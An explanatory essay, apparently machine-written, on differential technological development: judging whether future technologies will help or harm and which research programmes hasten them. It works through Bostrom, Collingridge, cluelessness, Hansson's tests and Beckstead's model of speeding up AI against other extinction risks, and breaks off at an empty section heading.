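# Predicting which technologies will be beneficial or harmful, and which research programmes will produce them

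## What it means to call a future technology beneficial or harmful

Differential technological development is a strategy for research and technology policy. It aims to delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that reduce it, so that they arrive in a safer order. Governments, companies and philanthropic funders carry out parts of it when they subsidise clean energy, fund vaccine research or restrict work on biological weapons. The strategy is difficult because they have to judge a technology before it exists and know which grant, prize, subsidy or ban would change when it arrives.

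Predicting whether a technology will be beneficial or harmful is a different task from predicting which research programmes will produce it, and a funder can succeed at one and fail at the other. A funder might correctly judge that a vaccine is worth having but back a programme that does nothing to hasten it, or back a programme that works as intended but hastens a technology the world would have been better off without. Philosophers, economists, historians and forecasters have worked on parts of the problem, but their evidence is hard to use until "beneficial" and "harmful" are clearly defined, which takes more care than one might expect.

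### Where the idea comes from

The practice is older than the name. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who taught cities how to withstand attack, in the hope of making conquest impractical. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways in which humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. (Later writers, Sandberg among them, often credit Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead, which is twelve years too late.)

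Bostrom thought that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a technology that has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could destroy the biosphere. Governments can, however, influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant having vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics arrive as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible.

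Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this dismisses bans too quickly. House locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has plausibly stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. His point is compatible with trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, since an imperfect ban that delays a technology by twenty years does that too.

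Two decades after Bostrom's paper, a group based mostly at Oxford adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) presents it as one way to generate policy options, which decision-makers should then weigh on wider grounds. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), changes the name and describes how to reduce specific risks across a portfolio of technologies by using their effects on one another. Its model case is climate change, where governments advanced low-emission energy to limit the harm from fossil fuels. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define four classes of technology in the post that announced the preprint. The examples in the table come from Sandberg and Bostrom.

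| Class | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-increasing | Causes insidious harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Laboratory methods that make a dangerous virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power station |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk but leaves the risky technology as it is | A vaccine against a potential biological weapon |
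| Substitute | Gives similar benefits at less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

The line between safety and defensive technology is blurry. Sandberg gives seat belts, airbags and crumple zones as examples of defensive technology, but a crumple zone is surely a modification of the car. The distinction is still useful in practice. A vaccine can protect people without the cooperation of whoever builds a biological weapon, but a safety technology does nothing unless the people who run the risky technology adopt it, and they may not want to. Sandberg mentions permissive action links, the code locks that the United States began putting on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The military resented them, adoption lagged for years, and officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

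Each of these classes describes how a technology relates to a particular risk. A technology usually has many other effects, so knowing its class isn't enough to tell whether it is beneficial overall. Cars kill many people, but most people would still rather live in a world that has them. A defensive technology can also cause harm. Nielsen points out that an army could vaccinate its own side, withhold the vaccine from everyone else, and then release the disease.

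### Sign, speed-up and a formula

The *sign* of a technology is positive if its arrival, or its earlier arrival, makes the world better on balance, and negative if it makes the world worse. A *programme* is any deliberate effort that changes what gets developed, such as a grant scheme, a mission agency, a prize, a subsidy or a restriction. The *speed-up* is how much sooner a technology arrives with a programme than without it, so a restriction that works has a negative speed-up.

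Sandbrink and colleagues note that their approach is of practical use only to someone who can anticipate impacts and can also intervene in relative timing. They find both "sometimes viable". Those two abilities correspond to the two factors in a rough formula for the value of a programme:

value of programme ≈ sum over all technologies of (speed-up × value of that technology arriving one month earlier)

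In symbols, V ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …, with one term for each technology the programme affects. The sum matters because a programme aimed at one technology will often speed up others that share its instruments or staff.

A hypothetical grant for work on viruses brings a new vaccine method forward by 12 months. It also brings a hazardous laboratory method forward by 3 months, because the same techniques are useful elsewhere. If each earlier month of the vaccine method does v of good and each earlier month of the hazardous method does h of harm, the grant's net benefit is 12v − 3h, which is negative only if h is more than four times v. The funder therefore needs to judge only whether h is more than four times v, and can do so without putting an absolute value on either technology. That question is much easier to argue about than whether "virology" is good.

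The formula is only an approximation, mainly because the value of getting a technology a month earlier depends on what else has arrived. Suppose that without the grant the hazardous method would arrive in month 30 and the vaccine method in month 36, and that with the grant they would arrive in months 27 and 24. Suppose also that the vaccine provides 1 unit of benefit a month in ordinary medical use, and that the hazard does 5 units of harm a month while there is no vaccine and 1 unit a month once there is. The formula, with h at 5, gives 12 − 15 = −3, so the grant looks harmful. A month-by-month count gives a different result. It can stop at month 36, because the two worlds are the same after that. Without the grant, six unprotected months of the hazard do 30 units of harm, and there is no vaccine benefit. With the grant, nine protected months do 9 units of harm and twelve months of the vaccine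 provide 12 units of benefit, for a net gain of 3. The grant is therefore worth +33, and nearly two thirds of that comes from reversing the order of arrival.

Bostrom makes this kind of argument in his original paper. He held that superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one, should be developed before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could help design defences against dangerous nanomachines and so shorten the period of vulnerability, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen replies that this is not obvious, because developing superintelligence early would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and wonders how much such judgements depend on whichever danger people are discussing at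 the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model the same dependence in *Technology Speed Limits*. They study a technology that is either good or bad, where nobody knows which and nobody can reverse a decision to scale it up. In one extension, a bad technology turns good at some rate as researchers find remedies and legislators write rules. A technology can therefore be harmful on balance this year and beneficial in ten years without itself changing. The extension also assumes that harms are no easier to mitigate, and may be harder, once the technology is large, so scaling up slowly postpones any gains but raises the chance that a remedy exists by the time it is needed.

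### Better than what, for how long, and by whose standard

Whether a technology is beneficial or harmful always depends on the alternative it is compared with. Consider geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. Nielsen notes that Bostrom, in a 2019 paper, warned against forms of it that would let single individuals drastically change the climate, while other people consider it a tool against global warming, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon. Geoengineering may look beneficial compared with unchecked warming, but it adds mostly risk if the world would otherwise have cut its emissions. Two people can therefore accept all of Robock's findings and still disagree about whether geoengineering is beneficial, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

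The time horizon matters at least as much. The online primer *Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano's argument against valuing general progress too highly. If one could replace the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the people of that century would live better, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. On this view, faster progress brings a temporary gain. The loss from a catastrophe that destroys civilisation is permanent, and it grows with the length of the future one counts.

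Two people who agree on every probability can disagree about whether the virus grant is beneficial because they count different numbers of future years. Suppose each month sooner that the vaccine arrives adds 0.001 of a year's worth of human welfare, and each month sooner that the hazard arrives carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending civilisation. For someone who counts the next 50 years, the expected loss from a hazard month is 50/100,000, or 0.0005, of a year's welfare. That is half the gain from a vaccine month, and the grant is clearly good. For someone who counts the next 1,000 years, the expected loss is 0.01 of a year's welfare, ten times the vaccine gain, and the grant is clearly bad. The grant changes from good to bad when the period counted reaches 400 years.

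Whether a technology is beneficial or harmful also depends on the standard of value, including whose welfare counts. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that the primer reprints, Bostrom imagines a technology that gives a small benefit to the country that sponsors it and imposes a larger total harm on everyone. It is beneficial by a narrow national standard but harmful by a global one. The judgement can also depend on how people value additional wealth. Clancy, in *When Technology Goes Bad*, describes a thought experiment by the economist Charles Jones in which artificial intelligence raises the growth of income per head from 2% to 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year that it kills everyone. In Jones's models, if additional wealth quickly loses value to people as they get richer, they choose at some level of wealth to stop growth and keep what they have. If it loses value slowly, they may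 go on taking the gamble for ever.

Even people who share values can disagree about whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think the answer is obvious for a given technology, yet give opposite answers. One of his examples is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It looks defensive, but many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that its rival might panic. This dispute is mostly about how governments would behave. Brain-computer interfaces might strengthen human thinking or give companies a way to manipulate it, and much of the disagreement about them seems to come from people picturing different owners and designs. Bostrom listed surveillance in 2002 among the technologies that reduce risk, because it helps governments enforce rules. Nielsen expects it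 to increase risk by default, and many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Better evidence would narrow this disagreement but probably not end it, because the two sides are also weighing liberty against security.

Nielsen's evidence is his own conversations, which cannot show how common such splits are. The splits still lead him to doubt whether differential technological development is a usable category for the long-run effects of new technologies. He grants that the answer is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety engineering. Sandberg is more optimistic. He concedes that judgements of sign are often unreliable, and cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer while its effects are still unknown. But he thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive and that a new long-lived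 environmental toxin is roughly negative. He adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often disagree less about what would make it safer. If he is right, a funder can sometimes act on v for a safety measure without settling v for the technology it makes safer.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom doubts that a world that never gets a given technology is usually an available option, which matters because one way to judge a technology is to compare a world that has it with a world that never does. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, and does not specify which machines will provide them.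 If one route to a capability goes unfunded, general advances in instruments and understanding will eventually make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough, or will open another route to the same capability.

Bostrom argues that the conjecture is not a tautology because it could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Sandberg adds that, strictly speaking, the conjecture must be false, since time and resources are finite and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of their parts. He finds this uninteresting, because what matters is whether a civilisation could get an important capability if someone in it wanted to. He supports the conjecture with cases such as Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which was conceived in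 the 1820s and which engineers had mostly built by 1991. Such cases are weak evidence because they are drawn from old ideas that someone eventually built. The conjecture also has no deadline, so its defenders can always say that an unbuilt idea will be built later.

People often argue from beliefs of this kind that cutting a technology's funding is pointless because somebody will develop it anyway. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that researchers almost never use this argument against increasing their funding, though it applies there just as well. He concludes that people should work on timing and circumstances. Even if a technology is bound to come, funders and governments can affect when it comes, who develops it and in what context, all of which shape its effects. In the formula, the conjecture rules out "never" as an alternative for most technologies but leaves the months of speed-up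 or delay.

Sandberg uses two alternative histories to show why the order of invention matters, even when people end up with the same capabilities. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and had they come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that devastated the New World. Had space rocketry come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled off the planet by the time anyone could fight a nuclear war.

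The conjecture can also be true and still matter less in practice than it seems to. "In the end" may mean centuries, and a funder planning for the next thirty years can treat a long enough delay as prevention. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans have apparently held, which Sandberg explains by the fact that hardly anybody wanted to clone humans.

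## Arguments that the effects of a technology cannot be known in advance, and the replies

A ban that delays a technology by twenty years is worthwhile only if the technology would have done harm in those years, and somebody has to judge that before the technology exists. Several philosophers and historians have argued that nobody can. If they are right, funders can never know whether they should bring a technology forward, even if they know how to.

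An argument that prediction is useless has to show that even a rough comparison of harm and benefit is impossible, and most of these arguments establish something weaker. The funder of the hypothetical virus grant, for example, needed only a rough comparison of the hazard's harm with the vaccine's benefit, and could leave most of their effects unknown.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It goes roughly like this:

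1. While a technology is new, people could still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so.
2. By the time they do know, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.
3. Controlling a technology well takes both the knowledge and the power to act on it, at the same time.
4. So nobody can control a technology well, early or late.

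The first premise is weaker than it looks because, as Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. A new factory process still burns fuel, uses up materials and leaves waste, and chemists can work out where the waste will go without knowing much about the process. Parson thinks most of the big successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over the past forty years dealt with familiar harms like these. He concedes that even then control usually came late (carmakers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone cleaned them up), and that delay is acceptable only if nature doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime.

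The hazardous method in the virus grant would do harm partly through an old mechanism, infection, so epidemiologists can say something useful about how many people an outbreak of a more easily spread virus would kill. They can say much less about how often someone would release it, because that depends on what people do. Parson's list of risks that governments manage badly includes those that depend strongly on human responses, those that work by a newly discovered mechanism, and those that come from broad, vaguely defined capabilities.

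The dilemma leaves out the possibility that early estimates may be biased as well as uncertain. Parson describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. They argue that political pressure leads officials to resolve this uncertainty in favour of bigger catches, so overfishing happens even where laws exist to prevent it. If something similar happens with new technologies, early estimates of their effects will be too optimistic, and a funder should correct for that.

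Collingridge thought that people could still control technology. He accepted that they would know little about a technology's harms early on, so he argued that they should choose technologies they could still change once the harms appeared. He wanted decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct, and he distrusted technologies that come in very large units and take many years to build, such as nuclear power.

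A made-up example shows how much this helps. Suppose a government can get its electricity from one large plant that costs 90 or from ten small ones that cost 10 each, and that a serious design fault would show up only in operation. A fault in the large plant wastes 90. If the small plants are built one after another, the fault shows up after the second and wastes 20. The small plants therefore cost 10 more if the design is sound and save 70 if it isn't, so they are the better choice if the chance of a fault is above one in eight. The government still has to forecast whether a fault is that likely, but this is much easier because it doesn't need to know what the fault would be.

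Not every technology can be introduced in small, reversible steps. Once a laboratory has published a method for making a virus more transmissible, nobody can unpublish it. Flexibility also has a drawback that is easy to miss in Collingridge's remedy. Parson notes that operators of complex systems such as reactors and airliners learn about rare accidents by running the same standardised system for years, and that much of this knowledge no longer applies after a major redesign. If the owners of a technology keep changing it, they may never build up that knowledge.

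### When people respond to the technology and to the forecast

A technology's effects depend on how people use it, which depends partly on what they expect, and a forecast can change what they expect. The conclusion is supposed to be that forecasting a technology's effects changes them.

The claim about use has plenty of support. Ihde (1999), in *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments*, calls technologies "multistable", meaning that the same technology can settle into several uses, each with its own side effects. He adds that people who take part at the research stage find prognosis even harder than the philosophers who usually arrive later. Santa Clara University's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* gives the example of a freeway where one driver slows to look at an accident, the driver behind reacts unpredictably, and nobody is in charge of the whole system.

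The freeway is a strange example, because traffic is quite predictable in bulk. Engineers know that closing a lane at rush hour will cause a queue, even though they can't predict what any one driver will do. Crowds are often predictable in this way, at least while people go on doing familiar things. The argument is stronger for technologies that people end up using for purposes nobody had in mind.

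Forecasts that change behaviour are less of a problem than they seem, because a public forecast can sometimes allow for its own influence, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose that when a forecaster announces that a share *p* of farmers will plant a new crop, the share who then plant it is r(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, because farmers fear a glut. If the forecaster announces 90%, only 45% plant, but if the announcement is 60%, then 60% plant, because 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A correct forecast exists whenever r is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the response jump.

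Sometimes there are several such forecasts, and the one people hear helps to decide what happens. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, may be an example. The philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, notes that it came roughly true because the computer industry used it as a roadmap. The mathematics is of limited use to a forecaster, who has to know r, which is mostly guesswork for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

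Funders can avoid part of this difficulty because they need forecasts conditional on what people do. For example, a warning that a pesticide will poison rivers is a forecast of what will happen without a ban, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to impose one. If the warning leads to a ban and the rivers stay clean, that does not show the warning was wrong.

Technology also changes people's values. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, warns that people might come to hold any of a vast range of values. Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, goes further, arguing that people who have lived with a technology will judge it by values it helped to form, so anyone who judges it for them today is being paternalistic. I expect this to matter for a technology that changes what people want from privacy or friendship, but very little for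 one that causes epidemics. Nordmann himself doubts that governments are doing enough about global warming, but doing more would mean deciding for people not yet born what climate they would want.

### Cluelessness

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) contains a more radical argument. He aimed it at consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their total consequences, but it applies to any attempt to judge a technology by all its effects. Almost anything people do alters the moment at which some couples conceive a child. A child conceived at a different moment is a different child, with different descendants, so the effects spread through the rest of history. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total, so nobody knows whether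 the total is good or bad.

A new railway or contraceptive changes when huge numbers of children are conceived, so the premises surely hold for technologies. Whether this matters for decisions depends on a distinction that Hilary Greaves draws in *Cluelessness* (2016).

In *simple cluelessness*, there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to favour one option over the other. Building the railway might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might not building it, and no evidence makes either more likely. Suppose the railway's foreseeable benefit is 1, and its unforeseeable effects are equally likely to be +1,000,000 or −1,000,000. The expected value of building it is still 1, so the foreseeable benefit is a good reason to build it, even though it may well turn out to be a disaster.

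*Complex cluelessness* is worse. It arises when there are reasons to think that one option's less foreseeable effects will tend to be much better, different reasons to think that the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The unknown effects don't cancel out, because the reasons on the two sides aren't symmetrical.

A technology's effects on who is born are mostly a matter of simple cluelessness, and a funder can ignore them. Its larger social effects usually involve complex cluelessness. For example, a faster way to make vaccines would prevent deaths in epidemics and might keep epidemics from destabilising governments. It would also train more people to handle dangerous viruses, and might make an army more willing to use such a virus, because it could vaccinate its own soldiers. These tendencies are real, but nobody has a good way to weigh them against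 each other.

One way to represent this is to replace the single estimate with a range. Suppose the funder of the virus grant can justify only a range of 1 to 20 for the ratio of the hazard's monthly harm to the vaccine's monthly benefit. The grant breaks even at a ratio of 4, so this range doesn't settle whether it is good on balance. If the range were 1 to 3, the grant would be good at every ratio in the range, even though the funder would still be ignorant of a great deal. Complex cluelessness therefore prevents the funder from settling some comparisons, but not all of them.

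Philosophers disagree about how to decide when a technology's effects are very hard to estimate. On the orthodox view, a rational person has a single best estimate, however shaky, and acts on it. But a different estimate would often have been just as reasonable. If rational people may instead hold a range of estimates, they may be free either to make a grant or to refuse it, which doesn't help someone who has to choose. Refusing isn't a safe default either, because the effects of withholding the grant are also unknown.

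A funder who cares mostly about the very long run should worry about cluelessness much more than a health ministry does. Over thirty years, the value of a vaccine depends mostly on how many people it saves and whether anyone misuses the methods behind it, and there is at least some evidence on both. Over ten thousand years, its value depends almost entirely on effects such as the stability of governments, on which there is very little evidence.

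### Crucial considerations

Even a careful comparison may leave something out. Bostrom uses the term *crucial consideration* for an idea or argument that, once people consider it, calls for a major change of direction rather than a small adjustment. Sceptics argue that nobody should trust the current verdict on a technology, because every such verdict rests on a list of considerations, these lists have often turned out to be incomplete, and a single missing item can reverse the verdict.

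The virus grant is a small example. It looked harmful until the funder considered the order of arrival, and it might look harmful again if someone thought of the vaccine's military uses.

In *Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark* (2007), Bostrom explains why the early stages of a technological revolution are an especially bad time to be confident. The long-run effects are hard to predict, and it is unclear how much anyone's choices can alter them. The revolution may also change culture, and perhaps human nature, and with them the standards people would use to judge it.

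All this supports humility, but the sceptical conclusion needs a stronger premise. Suppose a verdict is right as far as the known considerations go, that *n* considerations remain undiscovered, and that each of them independently has a probability *r* of reversing the verdict. The verdict is right in the end if an even number of them reverse it, which has probability

½ × (1 + (1 − 2*r*)ⁿ).

If *r* is 0.2, a single missing consideration leaves the verdict 80% likely to be right, and five leave it about 54% likely. The probability approaches one half as more considerations are missing, and can fall below it only if *r* is more than one half. A verdict therefore still has some value if it has survived a long search for missing considerations, though one reached quickly may be little better than chance.

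The model leaves out how much is at stake, and including it would strengthen the sceptic's case. A missing consideration that bears on human extinction could outweigh everything on the list, even if it is unlikely to exist. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom responds by recommending that the search for crucial considerations be a high priority. That is reasonable advice for a foundation allocating money over decades, but it gives no rule for when to stop searching, and delay can itself do harm, for example by holding back a vaccine.

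### Treating a possibility as a fact

People searching for overlooked considerations can easily start inventing them. Nordmann (2007) criticises a pattern he calls "if and then", in which a writer begins with a technology that might one day exist, moves to a consequence that seems to demand attention now, and forgets the "if". For example, *if* machines could read thoughts, *then* they would threaten privacy, so ethicists must work out rules for mind-reading. Nordmann argues that because such technology is highly speculative and ethical concern is scarce, ethicists should direct that concern to what is already happening, such as deep-brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode treats tremor or depression and can alter a patient's mood.

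Nordmann criticised one forecast that can now be checked. He quotes draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through brain activity. Patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw this as a typical case of using a trend in place of evidence. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but it was a better guide than Nordmann's scorn for it suggests. His distinction between such devices and machines that read thoughts was better justified, since the 2023 implant decoded the woman's attempts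 to speak, which she had to make deliberately.

People who defend speculative ethics answer that an unlikely outcome can still deserve attention if it is bad enough. That is correct as a point about expected value, but it gives no way to choose among the countless disasters that someone could imagine. The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, offers one. He defines a *mere possibility argument* as one that draws its conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have some consequence. The negative version has this form:

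> A can lead to B.
> B would be bad.
> So we should not do A.

Arguments from the mere possibility of harm are sometimes good. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even without any evidence that it is, because pulling the trigger has no benefit worth weighing against the risk. But most actions do have some benefit, and almost any action could conceivably start a quarrel that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests for such arguments.

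Suppose someone argues against doing A because it might lead to B. The *test of alternative effects* is to look for an opposite effect of A, B′, that is at least as plausible and important as B. If B and B′ are equally important, they cancel and the argument fails. If B′ is more important, there is a case for doing A. The *test of alternative causes* is to ask whether B, or something as bad, is just as plausible without A. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whichever ones were funded instead. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might remove salt from seawater cheaply, but so might biotechnology, and until someone outlines how either would do it, the hope is no reason to fund one over the other.

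Hansson later built these tests into a longer procedure. People first collect possibilities that point in different directions and let scientists refute them or make them more specific. They apply the two tests and judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, giving weight to those that are novel, are unlimited in space or time, or interfere with complex systems. They then look for a course of action they could defend in retrospect, however things turn out.

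One claim is that nanotechnology research may lead to flying robots the size of insects, which armies could use to attack. Hansson notes that armies could also use them to spy, and that the research might prevent a war if reliable intelligence on both sides makes war less likely. A critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots, and a defender can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute there, but we can take it further by using the rest of his procedure.

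Engineers could work out how much a small robot could carry, and how far. Armies can already kill from a distance with missiles, so military attack does poorly on the test of alternative causes. Assassination by a small group that nobody can trace does better, because it is harder to do with other weapons. It is still less serious than self-replicating machines would be, because robots that can't copy themselves wear out. A government can then imagine having to defend its decision after a series of assassinations, and also after a ban that achieved nothing because other countries continued the research. Funding ways to detect small robots while the research continues would probably be easier to defend in both cases than a ban or doing nothing.

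The procedure works best when scientific evidence can settle much of the question. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Particles from space with at least as much energy as those in the collider have always hit the planet, so the fear could be dismissed without putting a value on the Earth.

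The test of alternative effects works less well when there is little science to go on, because it counts B′ as plausible enough if nobody can tell whether it is more or less plausible than B. An advocate with some imagination can nearly always think of a benefit to set against a warning, and if nobody knows enough to compare the two, the test lets the benefit cancel the warning. This treats complex cluelessness as though it were simple. The test is safe only when the reasons for B and B′ really are equally poor. If one of them has a known mechanism behind it, they don't cancel.

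The philosopher Grunwald allows more room for speculation than Nordmann does. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he considers it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. For a funder, this means that a speculative scenario can be a good reason to study something even when it would be a poor reason to ban it.

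### Steering instead of predicting

Many scholars of technology policy favour a more practical response, which is to stop trying to predict a technology's effects and keep steering its development. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, began with the hope of predicting them. According to *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty*, it has not delivered such predictions but has helped public debate.

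Later forms of technology assessment begin during research and design. In *constructive technology assessment*, which Johan Schot and Arie Rip helped to develop in the Netherlands, users and critics take part while engineers are still designing the technology. *Real-time technology assessment*, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002, places social scientists alongside a research programme from the start. *Anticipatory governance* combines such work with public engagement and exercises in which participants imagine several possible futures. Its supporters say the exercises let people practise responding to different outcomes and should not be read as forecasts.

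Nordmann thinks that even this requires too much knowledge of the future. He describes physics students who had to drop a ball onto a marked spot while running across a basketball court. They knew the law of inertia, but many released the ball directly above the spot and missed. Basketball players do well without relying on the law. Firefighters and pilots also prepare for accidents by training, and Nordmann wants institutions to prepare for new technologies in the same way. He adds that experts looking for future energy technologies overlooked fracking, which was an old idea. His examples partly weaken his argument, because pilots can train for engine failure only because engines have failed before, and nobody has that kind of practice with an unprecedented technology.

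Stirling (2014), in *Towards innovation democracy?*, focuses more on who chooses the direction of innovation. He argues that there are many possible paths in food, energy or health, and that money spent on one is not available for the others, yet governments treat innovation as a race along a single track and ask only whether to go forward and how fast. Those with the most power tend to choose the path, and an economy can advance quickly in the wrong direction. He wants policymakers to ask "which way?", "who says?" and "why?", bring more people into the decision and support a variety of paths at once. He also defends precaution, partly because it guards against mistaking a lack of evidence of harm for evidence that there is no harm.

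These are sensible proposals, and supporting several paths does protect against having picked a bad one. But no government can fund every path, so somebody has to choose which ones to include, and that requires some idea of where each path leads and which outcomes are better. Stirling makes such judgements himself when he names renewable energy and ecological farming as directions that have struggled for support, and suggests that fracking may be a mistake. Wider participation can change whose values count in these choices, but the participants still have to work out what a technology will do.

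Nordmann argues that people can use ideas of a better world, with more welfare and justice, to choose a direction without forecasting anything. He acknowledges that such ideas give no hint of the causal path to that world. A funder choosing between two grant proposals needs some idea of that path, because both applicants will claim to serve welfare and justice.

Steering does shorten the forecasts that people need. If harm shows up quickly, a body that reviews a technology every year and can reverse its previous decision has to see only about a year ahead. But the cancers caused by asbestos, which Stirling lists among the innovations that later proved misguided, often appear thirty years or more after exposure. A yearly review that looked only for current cases could find nothing for about thirty years, and by then the people who were going to fall ill would already have breathed it in.

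## Formal models of speeding up, delaying and waiting

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of decisions about technologies that might end civilisation, because a funder can't try out such a technology and review the results every year. Most of these models rely on guessed inputs, so their answers don't deserve much trust. The models are still useful for showing which quantity a decision depends on and at what value the answer changes. For the virus grant, that quantity was the ratio of the hazard's monthly harm to the vaccine's monthly benefit, and the answer changed at 4.

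### How much safety a year of research buys

Nick Beckstead built a model of this kind in 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, and described it in a blog post titled *Differential technological development* (the primer quoted earlier has the same name). He wanted to know whether faster progress towards advanced AI would raise or lower the chance of human extinction. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But safe AI might protect people from engineered pandemics and other dangers, so getting it sooner would mean fewer years of exposure to them.

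Beckstead took his figures from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), which reported an informal survey of people at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%, and the median for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%. Beckstead assigned the remaining 14 percentage points to other risks and spread them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. He assumed these risks would become negligible once people had developed advanced AI safely.

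Bringing AI forward by one year then removes 0.165 points of other risk. That gain would be cancelled if AI risk rose by 0.165 points from its original 5, an increase of 3.29%. In general, if AI risk is *R* times as large as all other risks together, the break-even rise for each year of speed-up is 1/(85*R*) of the original AI risk.

| AI risk as a multiple of all other extinction risk | Proportional rise in AI risk that cancels one year of speed-up |
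| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11.76% |
| 0.3 | 3.92% |
| 1 | 1.18% |
| 3 | 0.39% |
| 10 | 0.12% |

Brian Tomasik, who commented on the post, put the multiple close to 10 and concluded that the model still advises against speeding up AI.

The table doesn't show how much AI risk would rise, and Beckstead couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to model that, so he gave an example. Suppose 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Losing one of those years adds 0.125 percentage points of risk on average, which is less than 0.165, so speeding up AI makes extinction less likely. If 10 years of research would halve the risk, losing a year adds 0.25 points, and speeding up AI makes extinction more likely. The break-even point is about 15 years, because 2.5 divided by 0.165 is roughly 15.

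People who accept the rest of the model therefore only need to agree on whether researchers could halve the risk in less than about 15 years. But the rest of the model is hard to accept because nuclear weapons, for example, might stay dangerous in a world with advanced AI. If AI removed less than about three quarters of the other risks, speeding it up would do harm even in the 20-year example.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the other risks are spread evenly over time. Suppose instead that all 14 points fall between 2060 and 2080, while some new weapon is spreading, at 0.7 points a year. Bringing AI forward from 2050 to 2049 then removes none of this risk, but bringing it forward from 2070 to 2069 removes 0.7 points, over four times as much as in Beckstead's version.

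The inputs also record what some conference participants thought in 2008, and Beckstead had little confidence in them. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. The 14-point gap between the two medians is also unreliable, because the medians may come from different people and the gap may not match anyone's view of the other risks. Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands.

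### State risk and transition risk

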